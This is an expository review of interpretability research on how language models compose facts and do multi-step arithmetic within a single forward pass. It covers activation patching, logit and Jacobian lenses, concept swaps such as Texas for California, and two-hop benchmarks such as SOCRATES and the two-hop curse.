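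Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Given a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, a model can string the numbers together as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 without working out a or b. The marble problem allows the same shortcut, since its text directly gives 47 + 25 − 38. The shortcut fails if Tom has 90 marbles and gives away as many as Ann has, and Ann has 47 plus 25. The right answer is 90 − 72 = 18, but stringing the numbers together gives 90 − 47 + 25 = 68.

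Large models show a similar weakness. On three-step problems without written steps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two of the equations subtracted a variable, whatever the order. It did better on nine-step problems that subtracted no variable, which is hard to explain if the model computes each value in turn. But the evidence for large models comes only from their answers, so it doesn't establish which shortcut they use.

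The order of the equations can still matter in longer problems. In the reversed order, a model reads A = B − 1 first and can't compute anything until it reaches E = 8 at the end. When Yu reversed the equations, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 89.0 percent on three-step problems and from 65.2 to 14.9 percent on five-step problems. The accuracy of the Mistral model with the visible intermediate values fell further on three-step problems, from 78.2 to 13.7 percent.

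### Dots between the question and the answer

Putting meaningless filler text, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer helps some models solve problems without written steps. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on problems such as finding 3da − 79 when ab is 51 and da is 2ab − 21. The intermediate quantities are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on such problems from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi's from 18 to 36 percent. On a simpler addition task, counting sequences and the alphabet helped about as much as dots. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

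This ability is fairly recent. Brauer and colleagues report that a 2023 study found no benefit from replacing written steps with dots, but later work by Greenblatt found gains in several commercial models. In one case, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that combine three facts.

The dots add positions where the model can do more work in parallel, but they don't add layers. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to examples that DeepSeek answered correctly and looked for the intermediate value, such as the 81 above. When they combined the readings from all the dots, that value was among the top two numbers in 82 percent of cases. The logit lens has no training of its own, so it couldn't have learned to compute the 81 from copies of other numbers.

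The dots also influence the answer. The researchers replaced the information available to later tokens from the dots with the corresponding information from a problem with a different middle value. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's predictions. The model's answer changed in 35 percent of cases, but to the other problem's answer in only 6 percent. So the dots carry relevant information, but the model probably doesn't rely on them alone.

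Even without filler, the intermediate values appeared in DeepSeek at the answer position, with values from earlier steps in earlier layers. This is consistent with the model calculating step by step within a single forward pass. In Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, the middle values were missing. The studies used different models and methods, so their results may not conflict.

### Moving a state from written steps into a direct answer

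When a model can solve a problem with written steps but not without them, some of its activations during the written solution might supply the information it lacks when answering directly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 percent of the problems with written steps and 8.7 percent without. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2 percent with written steps and 19.8 percent without.

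The researchers copied the state of one token in the written solution, at one layer, to the last position of the direct prompt. For over 99 percent of the questions, at least one such patch led to the correct answer. But they tried every token of the solution at about half the layers, or nearly 3,000 patches per question for a typical Llama solution, so one success is weak evidence of what a typical state contains. When they replaced the states used in the successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7 percent of those patches still led to the correct answer.

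The successful patches often seem to have made the model write out steps after all. With Llama, states from verbs worked in 42 percent of attempts, and states from the results of calculations in only 19 percent. If the patches had supplied a missing intermediate quantity, one would expect states from results to work better than states from verbs. Patches also worked best with states from the first quarter of the solution, when the model had written few results.

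Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran a follow-up on 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They combined the states that worked for a question and those that didn't into a single direction. Rotating the direct prompt's last state to that direction raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46 to 85 percent, above the 69 percent it reached with full written solutions. The model then wrote 19 tokens on average, including short steps where it had to calculate.

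The researchers needed the correct answer to build each direction, because they used it to sort the states. A direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46 percent. The experiment shows that a small change can lead the model to the right answer, but the model would still need a way to find that change for a new question.

### How much fits into a direct answer

The gap on GSM8K is a simple measure of how much these small models depend on written steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps models can complete at once without writing them out, where each step retrieves a value and combines it with the result so far. Even DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 failed at more than six. Writing out the steps raised the limit considerably. The limit of six depends on the kind of step, and newer models may manage more.

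Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* measures a maths problem's difficulty by how long it would take a person to solve. It estimates the human solving time at which a model answering immediately is right half the time. This makes problems of different kinds comparable, but the human times are themselves estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 judged how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would need. Redwood Research considers these estimates roughly reasonable and says timing real people would be better.

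## The capital of the state containing Dallas: tracing one two-step answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in one forward pass. A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated item that connects the two facts. Finding and using a bridge entity without writing it is called latent composition. But the model could also have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that both latent composition and memorization contribute to this answer.

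### Two chains that meet at Austin

In the attribution graph for this prompt, the researchers grouped features with similar meanings and roles. One group represents Texas. Another, "say a capital", pushes the model to output the name of some capital. The researchers settled the labels and groups before testing them on the model, so the results couldn't influence those choices.

The simplified graph has two chains that end at the same place:

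Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

An arrow means one group raised the activity of the next. The first chain supplies the state and the second supplies the kind of answer. Neither chain alone determines the answer, since Texas has many cities and there are 50 state capitals.

As with 36 + 59, the researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

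These results support the division into two chains. They are weaker evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would also start from the Dallas features, so suppressing those features would disrupt either route.

### Replacing Texas with California

To test the Texas step, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found a matching graph, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they then suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

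Replacing Texas with California in the activations shows much more than reading out Texas would have. The word "Dallas" probably activates a representation of Texas in many sentences where the state is irrelevant, such as one about the city's airport. As with the swap that changed 1995 to 1998 in a journal citation, the expected result is a particular wrong answer, here "Sacramento", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To produce it, the rest of the network has to use California as it normally uses Texas and supply the capital.

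A remaining alternative is that the California features might carry some of the answer, since they come from a prompt whose answer is Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues kept the "say Sacramento" features in a separate group, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also replaced Texas with places that aren't US states. This worked too, but in some cases they had to activate the new features more strongly. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into a mechanism that was processing a state. The stronger activation also makes these cases less convincing, because a large enough change might produce an answer through connections that normally matter little.

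### A shortcut alongside the two steps

The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. Contributions to an output's score add up, so both routes can support Austin at once, and there may be no single route that the model used.

Suppose the route through Texas adds 6 points to Austin's score, the shortcut adds 3, and the best competing answer has 5. The model would still answer "Austin" without the shortcut, but not without the route through Texas. If the shortcut added 7 points instead, the model would give the same answer, but either route alone would be enough to produce it.

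The swap doesn't show which case applies. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, the model answered Sacramento even though the Dallas features still supported Austin through the shortcut. But the researchers had pushed the Texas features below zero, which could lower Austin's score more than removing them would. So the experiment shows that the intermediate state can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributed to the original answer.

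Lindsey and colleagues describe cases like this as existence proofs. The Dallas prompt shows that a production language model can find an unstated fact and use it within a forward pass. Showing that the model usually does so would require testing many questions, and this case was selected from the roughly one in four prompts on which the method gave useful insight.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

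A later study from Anthropic tested such swaps on more prompts and newer models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It works like the logit lens, but instead of skipping the remaining layers it replaces them with an estimate of their average effect:

J = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h

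word scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here h is the residual stream at one position in the middle layer, h_final is the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position, and W is the output matrix. The average covers 1,000 texts. A word therefore scores highly if the activation tends to make the model say it, immediately or later.

The lens also gives each word a direction v, which the researchers used to exchange one concept for another. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If c is the amount of each word in the activation, the swap is

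h_new = h + (c_spider − c_ant) · (v_ant − v_spider)

which changes nothing outside those two directions. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

The swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The trials covered 50 two-step factual prompts and used random replacements from the same category. These percentages don't measure how often the models reason in two steps, because a swap can fail when the direction for a word captures the concept badly, and it can succeed on a prompt where a shortcut also contributes.

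The researchers also tested whether the intermediate concept already contains the answer, for example whether the direction for "ant" includes some of "6". If it did, swapping the answers directly should work at the same depth as swapping the animals. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". Similarly, the direction for "California" might already include some of "Sacramento". This result makes that less plausible too, though the models and methods differ.

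If the model stores France as a general concept, one swap should change the answers to several questions. Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They were most reliable for countries and least reliable for number words. Failures were concentrated in trials where the lens had found little of the original concept.

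The lens also shows concepts that the model doesn't use for its current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" both when the model had to continue the text and when it had to name a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

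A failed swap doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. When the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the model reported a different line length but broke its lines in the same place. Line breaks depend on an internal character count, at least in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so line breaking probably relies on directions other than the J-lens directions for number words.

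### Where in the prompt the state matters

*MicroLens* applies the same lens to the Dallas prompt in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller open model. The lens ranks "Texas" highly at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 of 34, long before the model reaches the end of the sentence. Replacing Texas with California at that token in layer 21 changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Across 40 pairs of US cities, such replacements produced the new state's capital 92 percent of the time, about as often as copying in the entire activation from the other city's prompt. Replacing the city instead, such as Dallas with Oakland, worked only 65 percent of the time, and random changes never worked.

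"Texas" also becomes readable at the last token, from layer 23. But swapping the state there produced the new capital in at most 8 percent of pairs, and in the Dallas prompt it made the model answer "California". The model seems to look up the capital from the state stored at the city's name and to make little use of the copy at the last token.

Shalev Merin found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B with a more careful control. The prompts asked for the capital of the country containing a given city. At the city's last token, Shalev Merin replaced only the part of the activations that encodes the country with the corresponding part for another country, after removing anything that could be a copy of the city's name. The answer changed to the other country's capital in 79 percent of 1,038 cases. Exchanging two cities in the same country left the answer unchanged, as expected if the answer depends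 on the country.

A simple readout at the end of the prompt identified the country 92 to 100 percent of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing the entire activation at that position had no effect through layer 20. This is stronger evidence than a failed swap of one direction, because it doesn't depend on having found the right direction.

The order in which words become readable can also mislead. For cities outside the US, the J-lens found the capital at Gemma's last token no later than the country in 77 percent of cases. *MicroLens* points out that a memorized shortcut from city to capital would produce the same pattern. But swapping the country at the city's name still redirected 98 percent of the answers. Either the country matters despite this order, or the swap overrode a shortcut that normally contributes. The second is possible because the swap added four times as much of the new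 country as it removed of the old one.

### From a flag to a capital

The first step can also start from a picture. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the J-lens to models that take images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital. When they swapped the single direction for "Canada" with the one for "Australia", the model still answered Ottawa, although the same swap did change the answer when they asked which country the flag represents.

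Huang and Wang then described each country by up to 25 directions, chosen to reconstruct what distinguishes its activations from those of other countries. For Canada these include "maple". Replacing the whole set changed the model's answer to Canberra. In a test with 50 flags, even sets of five directions redirected nearly every answer, while a set of about eight word forms and translations of the country's name redirected fewer than half. They had excluded the names of the capitals when choosing the directions, to avoid importing the answer. The model therefore did use the country, and the single-name swap failed because the method was inadequate.

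They also tried 40 questions with a further step, such as which administrative division contains the capital. Changing the country from Canada to Greece turned "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". The model wrote the capital before the region here, so this isn't an example of two hidden steps in one forward pass. In another case, changing Denmark to Jamaica turned the airport code for the capital from CPH into SIN, Singapore's code, instead of KIN. Changing the country and the capital together worked better than changing the country alone.

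The swaps show that changing the country can redirect an answer, but not that the original answer depended on it. Huang and Wang tested that separately with a plain grey image, for which the model couldn't name the right capital. When they copied the country's part of the activations (up to 35 directions per country) from the flag run into the grey run, the model recovered the right capital in about 85 percent of cases. They then replaced that part in the flag run with its counterpart from the grey run, and the model usually still answered correctly. The selected part was both necessary and sufficient in only 15 percent of cases.

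Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the answers. The model may use a shortcut from the flag to the capital, like the one from Dallas to Austin. Or it may also encode the country in directions they didn't select, and so still answer in two steps. Their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In all three model families they examined, fewer of the original answers depended on the selected country components as the models got larger.

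## The mother of the singer of "Superstition": composition and shortcuts over many questions

The Dallas prompt shows that a model can find an unstated fact and use it within a forward pass, but one prompt can't show how often models do this. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of it in 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is Lula. Except where noted, the models in this section answered without written steps.

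### Recalling the singer and using him

The prompts cover 52 combinations of relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Yang and colleagues ran them on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and measured each hop separately.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", which they call the entity recall score. They compared it with the score from a prompt that doesn't describe Stevie Wonder, changing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). Changing the relation is the stricter control, because a song's title may activate its singer's name regardless of the relation in the prompt.

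For the second hop, they tested whether this recall affects the answer. They compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt, p₂, with its predictions after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

consistency = −½ · [H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)]

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under the other. The researchers computed the direction in which a small change to the activation raises recall fastest, then checked whether moving the activation in that direction also raises consistency. This works even when the model is wrong about the mother, because it compares the model's predictions with each other.

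The table gives the percentage of prompts with the expected result, at the best layer. Chance is 50 percent in every row.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| More recall gives more consistency | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The evidence for the first hop is strong and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second is moderate and doesn't grow. If raising recall always helps in prompts where the model uses the bridge, and helps half the time in all others, a 64 percent success rate would mean that the model uses the bridge in only 28 percent of prompts. The true share could be higher, because the test changes one layer at one token and would miss a bridge represented elsewhere in the model.

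For the 7B model, both tests succeeded in up to 46 percent of prompts when the comparison changed the song, against 25 percent by chance. But if the two results were independent, their separate success rates would give 0.71 × 0.64, or 45 percent. The joint rate therefore adds little to the separate ones and doesn't show that the two hops are linked within a prompt.

Results also differ widely between relations, which the averages don't show. For the president of the country with a given anthem, the song-style comparison (here, with another anthem) succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of prompts and the second-hop test in 82 to 89 percent. In the 70B model, 34 of the 52 combinations passed 80 percent on the first hop, but only five did on the second. According to the paper's abstract, the models use the full route in more than 80 percent of prompts for some relation types. The paper also claims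 strong evidence for up to 23 percent of types, but that count uses a lower threshold of 0.8², or 64 percent.

### Answering from part of the question

Neither measure requires the model to answer correctly, and a correct answer wouldn't show that it took both hops. For example, in "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The song and Yoko Ono appear together in many texts, so a model could link them without using the word "performer". It could also ignore the song and name the spouse of some famous performer.

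Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, test for both shortcuts by deleting part of the question. For example, they drop "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" if the model outputs "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of 'Imagine' is" or after "The spouse of the performer is". They repeat the test for each model because different models may have learned different shortcuts.

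*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up to the Llama 2 study that also filters questions by what models could have read. The researchers object to questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, because a model could reach the answer, the United States, simply by associating it with Johansson, who was born there. From about 100,000 candidate questions, they removed every one whose starting entity and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents. The documents come from six public corpora, which stand in for models' training data because most of it is secret. A further check with Google Search supported the main result.

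The remaining 7,232 questions form a dataset called SOCRATES. For each model, the researchers then removed questions that it could answer from a shortened prompt, and answers in which it wrote the bridge ("1984, United States") or listed several candidates. Their measure, latent composability, is

(questions with both facts and the two-hop answer right) / (questions with both facts right)

Without the filtering, average composability on a comparable set of questions was about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also examined *Compositional Celebrities*, an older dataset, and found that the person and the answer occur together in a single public corpus for 85 percent of its questions, and for 100 percent of those about the capital of a person's country.

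When entities occur together, a model could use a shortcut, but this doesn't show that it does. A strict filter therefore discards many questions that a model might have answered in two steps, and the ones it leaves are unusual. This makes SOCRATES good for showing that composition happens, but much less suited to estimating how often it happens on ordinary questions.

### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Claude had the highest overall composability, at 8.4 percent, and GPT-4o scored 7.6 percent. These low figures mostly reflect one kind of bridge:

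| Bridge entity | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

A country question might ask for the anthem of the country where a university is located. A year question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. The other 91 questions have a city or a university as the bridge. Over 96 percent of the questions in SOCRATES are year questions, because the filter removed most of the country questions. If country and year questions had equal weight, Claude would score about 45 percent instead of 8.4 percent.

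The researchers suggest that country facts appear more often in training, either together or already combined. In a test on Mistral 7B, the bridge was also easier to read from the activations when it was a country. This fits a failure in the first hop, where the model doesn't properly retrieve the year. The models do know the years, because a question counts only if the model can state both facts separately. GPT-4o's composability rose to 92.8 percent when it wrote out its reasoning.

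The clearest case of composition comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose complete training data is public, in the order used for training. The researchers could therefore confirm that the starting entity and the answer never occurred in the same training sequence. At some point in training, the model had learned both facts for 110 suitable questions, but it answered only 13 of these two-hop questions. In 12 of the 13, it learned the separate facts before it began to answer the combined question.

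Other questions give very different rates. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a question wrong when it gets each step right. On four tasks, including finding a park's country and then that country's capital, GPT-4o's gap was 49 percent. It therefore combined the steps about half the time, compared with 7.6 percent of the time on SOCRATES. The prompts for the four tasks contained ten solved examples, and the questions were not filtered for shortcuts. The gap shrank from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. It was 18 percent for o4-mini, which reasons in text before answering.

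All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have higher rates. More importantly here, the rates depend on the kind of question, so no single percentage describes how well a model composes facts.

### A bridge found too late

Biran and colleagues propose that a model that has stored both facts sometimes fails to combine them because it identifies the bridge too late. To complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", the model needs to retrieve the song's performer in an early layer and his spouse in a later one. If the model stores the fact about his spouse only in early layers, the computation may already have passed them by the time it identifies the bridge, John Lennon.

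To see when each entity appears, they used a tool called Patchscopes. It takes an activation from the question and substitutes it for the placeholder "x" in a different prompt, after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model then describes John Lennon, the activation contained enough information to identify him. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes uses the rest of the model to help decode an early layer's activation.

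The six models were from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. In questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable at the end of "the performer of 'Imagine'" in layer 8.9 on average, and the answer first became readable at the end of the prompt in layer 13.5. The other models showed the same order. The researchers also blocked the last token from attending to the song's last token and tried to read the bridge at the end of the prompt. In 78 to 97 percent of correct cases, at least one of these methods detected important information passing from the song to the end of the prompt.

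The timing of the bridge in failed cases supports the proposal less well. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared three layers later when the model failed to combine facts it could recall separately than when it succeeded. But the delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

Back-patching is a more direct test. Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then let the model continue, so that the information could pass through the early layers again. For 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers corrected the answer.

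These percentages count a question as a success if back-patching worked for any one of the possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Nobody could choose the right pair in advance without knowing the answer, and the researchers say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions. With so many attempts, some successes may also come from disturbing the model in a way that happened to help. Comparing back-patching with equally large random changes would show how many. Still, back-patching into the highest layers hardly ever helped, as the explanation predicts.

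*Back Attention* (2025) instead attributes many failures to the step where the model extracts the attribute that the question asks for, because the activations support conflicting answers. Its proposed remedy still resembles back-patching, since it lets lower layers attend to higher-layer states at other tokens. This improved accuracy in five language models and allowed a one-layer transformer to perform as well as a two-layer one. Extra processing in the early layers could help with either problem, so we can't tell from the improvement which one caused the failures.

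### When the answer is readable before the bridge

If a model works through a question one fact per stage, the bridges should appear before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, again using Patchscopes. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could recall every fact.

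Liu and colleagues found the usual order for two-hop questions. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at the starting entity's last token in layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the end of the prompt in layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared in layer 4.2, before the first bridge in layer 5.6. They call this reversal layer-order inversion.

This result shows that one can't extend Biran and colleagues' account to longer chains by adding a stage for each fact, though it doesn't contradict the order they found for two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues propose instead that early layers activate many entities related to the question, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

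An early answer could also be a guess. If a long question ends by asking for a continent, there are few possible answers, so the right one may be readable at the last token before the model has worked out anything about the starting entity. The researchers mean something similar when they describe the early answer as a signal "like intuition".

To test whether the signal matters, the researchers replaced single activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the starting entity. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the right answer's probability more than replacing them at the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, which answers more of the questions correctly, the last tokens mattered much less. The more capable model thus seems to rely less on the early signal, even though the answer is readable there. The country swaps in Gemma 3 4B showed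 that for two-hop questions, too, the order in which entities become readable is a poor guide to the route the computation takes.

### No readable bridge at all

A model sometimes answers correctly without a bridge showing up in any layer. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to follow the inputs, intermediate results and answers of 12 tasks through the layers of Llama 3 3B. When the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym appeared first, as in "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director didn't appear, as in *Cape Fear* to 1942 without Martin Scorsese.

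Most individual examples were clearly of one kind or the other, and the kind had little to do with accuracy. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the second kind direct processing, and found that it is most common when a fixed shift leads from the input's vector to the answer's:

v(answer) ≈ v(input) + t

where t is the same for every example of a task. How well this fits accounts for 65 percent of the variation between tasks in how visible the intermediate result is. The interpretation is that if the model can get from films to birth years by adding a single vector, it doesn't need the director.

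The film example may be less surprising than it looks. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1942 into 194 and 2, and the analysis concerns the first token. To produce 194, the model only has to get the decade right, and a film's age is a good clue to the decade of its director's birth. The possible decades may also have similar vectors, in which case a single shift would come close to most of them. The logit lens could also have missed the director, but similar results with Patchscopes and with an intervention on the activations make that less likely.

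A readable bridge also need not be the only one. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, asked models for the first letter of the colour of a banana and found that yellow, brown and green were all active in the middle layers. The letters Y, B and G then became active in a corresponding order. For questions about the countries where celebrities were born, they could predict the scores of all the possible answers from the scores of 117 countries with one matrix per type of question:

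answer scores ≈ Q · country scores

This explained more than half of the variation on average, starting about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The same matrices made useful predictions for invented people. The model may therefore carry several possible countries forward at once and look up the answer for each. But Shalev and colleagues did not test causality, and the questions came from *Compositional Celebrities*, where shortcuts are likely. A name that sounds Danish might activate Denmark and Sweden and, separately, their currencies. That would produce the same correlation even if the model did not use either country to reach the answer.

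### Heads that route the bridge

In the two-step route, the bridge has to reach the end of the prompt. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the attention heads that carry it there in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept a question only if the model knew both facts in the language of the question and failed shortened versions of the question in all five languages. For Llama, 10,059 of the 82,020 English questions met both conditions, and the model answered 35 percent of those correctly.

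They scored each head by

z(first hop) + z(both hops) − z(second hop)

where z is how important the head is for a type of question, relative to all other heads. A head for routing the bridge should matter when the model has to find John Lennon itself, and matter less when the prompt names him. After testing the best candidates by ablation, Kim and colleagues kept 70 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that contribute in all five languages. They also found smaller contributions from separate sets of heads for individual languages.

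Replacing the outputs of the shared heads with their averages reduced the typical probability of the right answer to between 13 and 43 percent of its original value, depending on the model and language. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The models answered some questions correctly in English but not in another language. Doubling the shared heads' outputs corrected 37 to 52 percent of these errors in Llama and 12 to 35 percent in Qwen, so in those cases the model had the knowledge it needed but had failed to use it. Doubling the outputs of random heads corrected an average of 10 percent in Llama and 5 percent in Qwen.

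The heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but it is less certain that they carry the bridge. Ranking the heads by importance for two-hop questions alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by the full score (correlation 0.96), so the comparison with one-hop questions did little to single out routing. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to confirm that the bridge was readable in the layers containing the language-specific heads, but they did not check this for the shared heads. A better test would be to swap the shared heads' outputs between a question about John Lennon and one about another singer. If the answer became the other singer's spouse, the heads would have to be carrying either the singer's identity or the answer itself.

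### A four-part check for one question

These studies provide the steps for checking how a model answered a single question, which rates over thousands of questions don't establish. The steps are shown here for the title question.

| Part | Test | Result that supports two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | Ask for the singer of "Superstition" and for the mother of Stevie Wonder | The model answers "Stevie Wonder" and "Lula" |
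| No answer from partial input | Ask for "the mother of the singer" and "the mother of 'Superstition'" | The model doesn't answer "Lula" to either |
| Bridge readable | Read the activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" | Stevie Wonder appears, and more clearly than after "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" |
| Bridge causally used | Replace Stevie Wonder with Michael Jackson in the activations, then remove Stevie Wonder without a replacement | The answer changes to Katherine, Jackson's mother, and "Lula" becomes less likely after the removal |

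The first part separates missing knowledge from a failure to combine facts. If a model doesn't know who Stevie Wonder's mother is, we can't tell from a wrong answer to the full question whether it can combine facts.

The title question would probably not pass the document filter used for SOCRATES, because any long biography of Stevie Wonder is likely to name both his mother and "Superstition". That alone shouldn't disqualify it, since the shortened prompts test whether a particular model has learned the link between the song and the mother. But a model might also have memorized the full question with its answer, and no shortened prompt would reveal that.

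The third part is weak evidence either way. A different tool might find a bridge entity that this one misses, and the representation of Stevie Wonder could be active just because the prompt mentions his song.

The fourth part matters most, and it needs both experiments. If the swap produces "Katherine", the model can look up a mother from the singer in its activations, as with the states in the Dallas prompt and the countries in Huang and Wang's flag questions. The model may still have produced "Lula" by a shortcut in the original run, and the removal tests for this. If the removal has no effect, either another route was enough to produce the answer or the removal missed part of the bridge.

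For the title question, the Llama 2 study offers a version of the third part and a weak form of the fourth, a small push towards Stevie Wonder instead of a swap. Its results are frequencies for groups of questions, such as those about the mothers of singers, so they can't show whether Llama 2 used Stevie Wonder as an intermediate step on this one. A different model would need to be tested separately.

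## Knowing both facts but failing to combine them

Researchers studying how an already trained language model combines facts have to guess which facts appeared together in its training texts. They can avoid this by teaching a model invented facts. If the name of Russ's spouse and the spouse's birthplace never appear in the same document, the model can't have learned a direct link between Russ and the city. A correct answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" must then come from combining the two facts. Unless noted otherwise, the training experiments in this section test answers given without written steps.

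### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. Each fact appeared in separate documents, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so the models could learn how to answer such questions. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

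The models learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they wrote the spouse's name before answering. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, and Llama got none right.

An accuracy of zero could hide partial success, for instance if the model ranked the right city second. The researchers therefore also measured the loss. For Llama and Qwen, the loss was almost the same for the right city as for a random city from the test set, which means the training had not made the right city noticeably more likely than a wrong one.

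Balesni and colleagues called this failure the two-hop curse and concluded that language models lack a general ability to compose facts latently. They softened that conclusion in a revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), after an experiment in which only one of the two facts was invented.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

In the new experiment, Llama 3 8B learned invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". It was then tested on two-hop questions, which required both an invented fact and a natural fact from its original training, such as when Scala was released. It recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the natural ones, but it correctly answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. If it could answer correctly only when it recalled the natural fact, it combined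 the two facts in about three out of ten of those cases.

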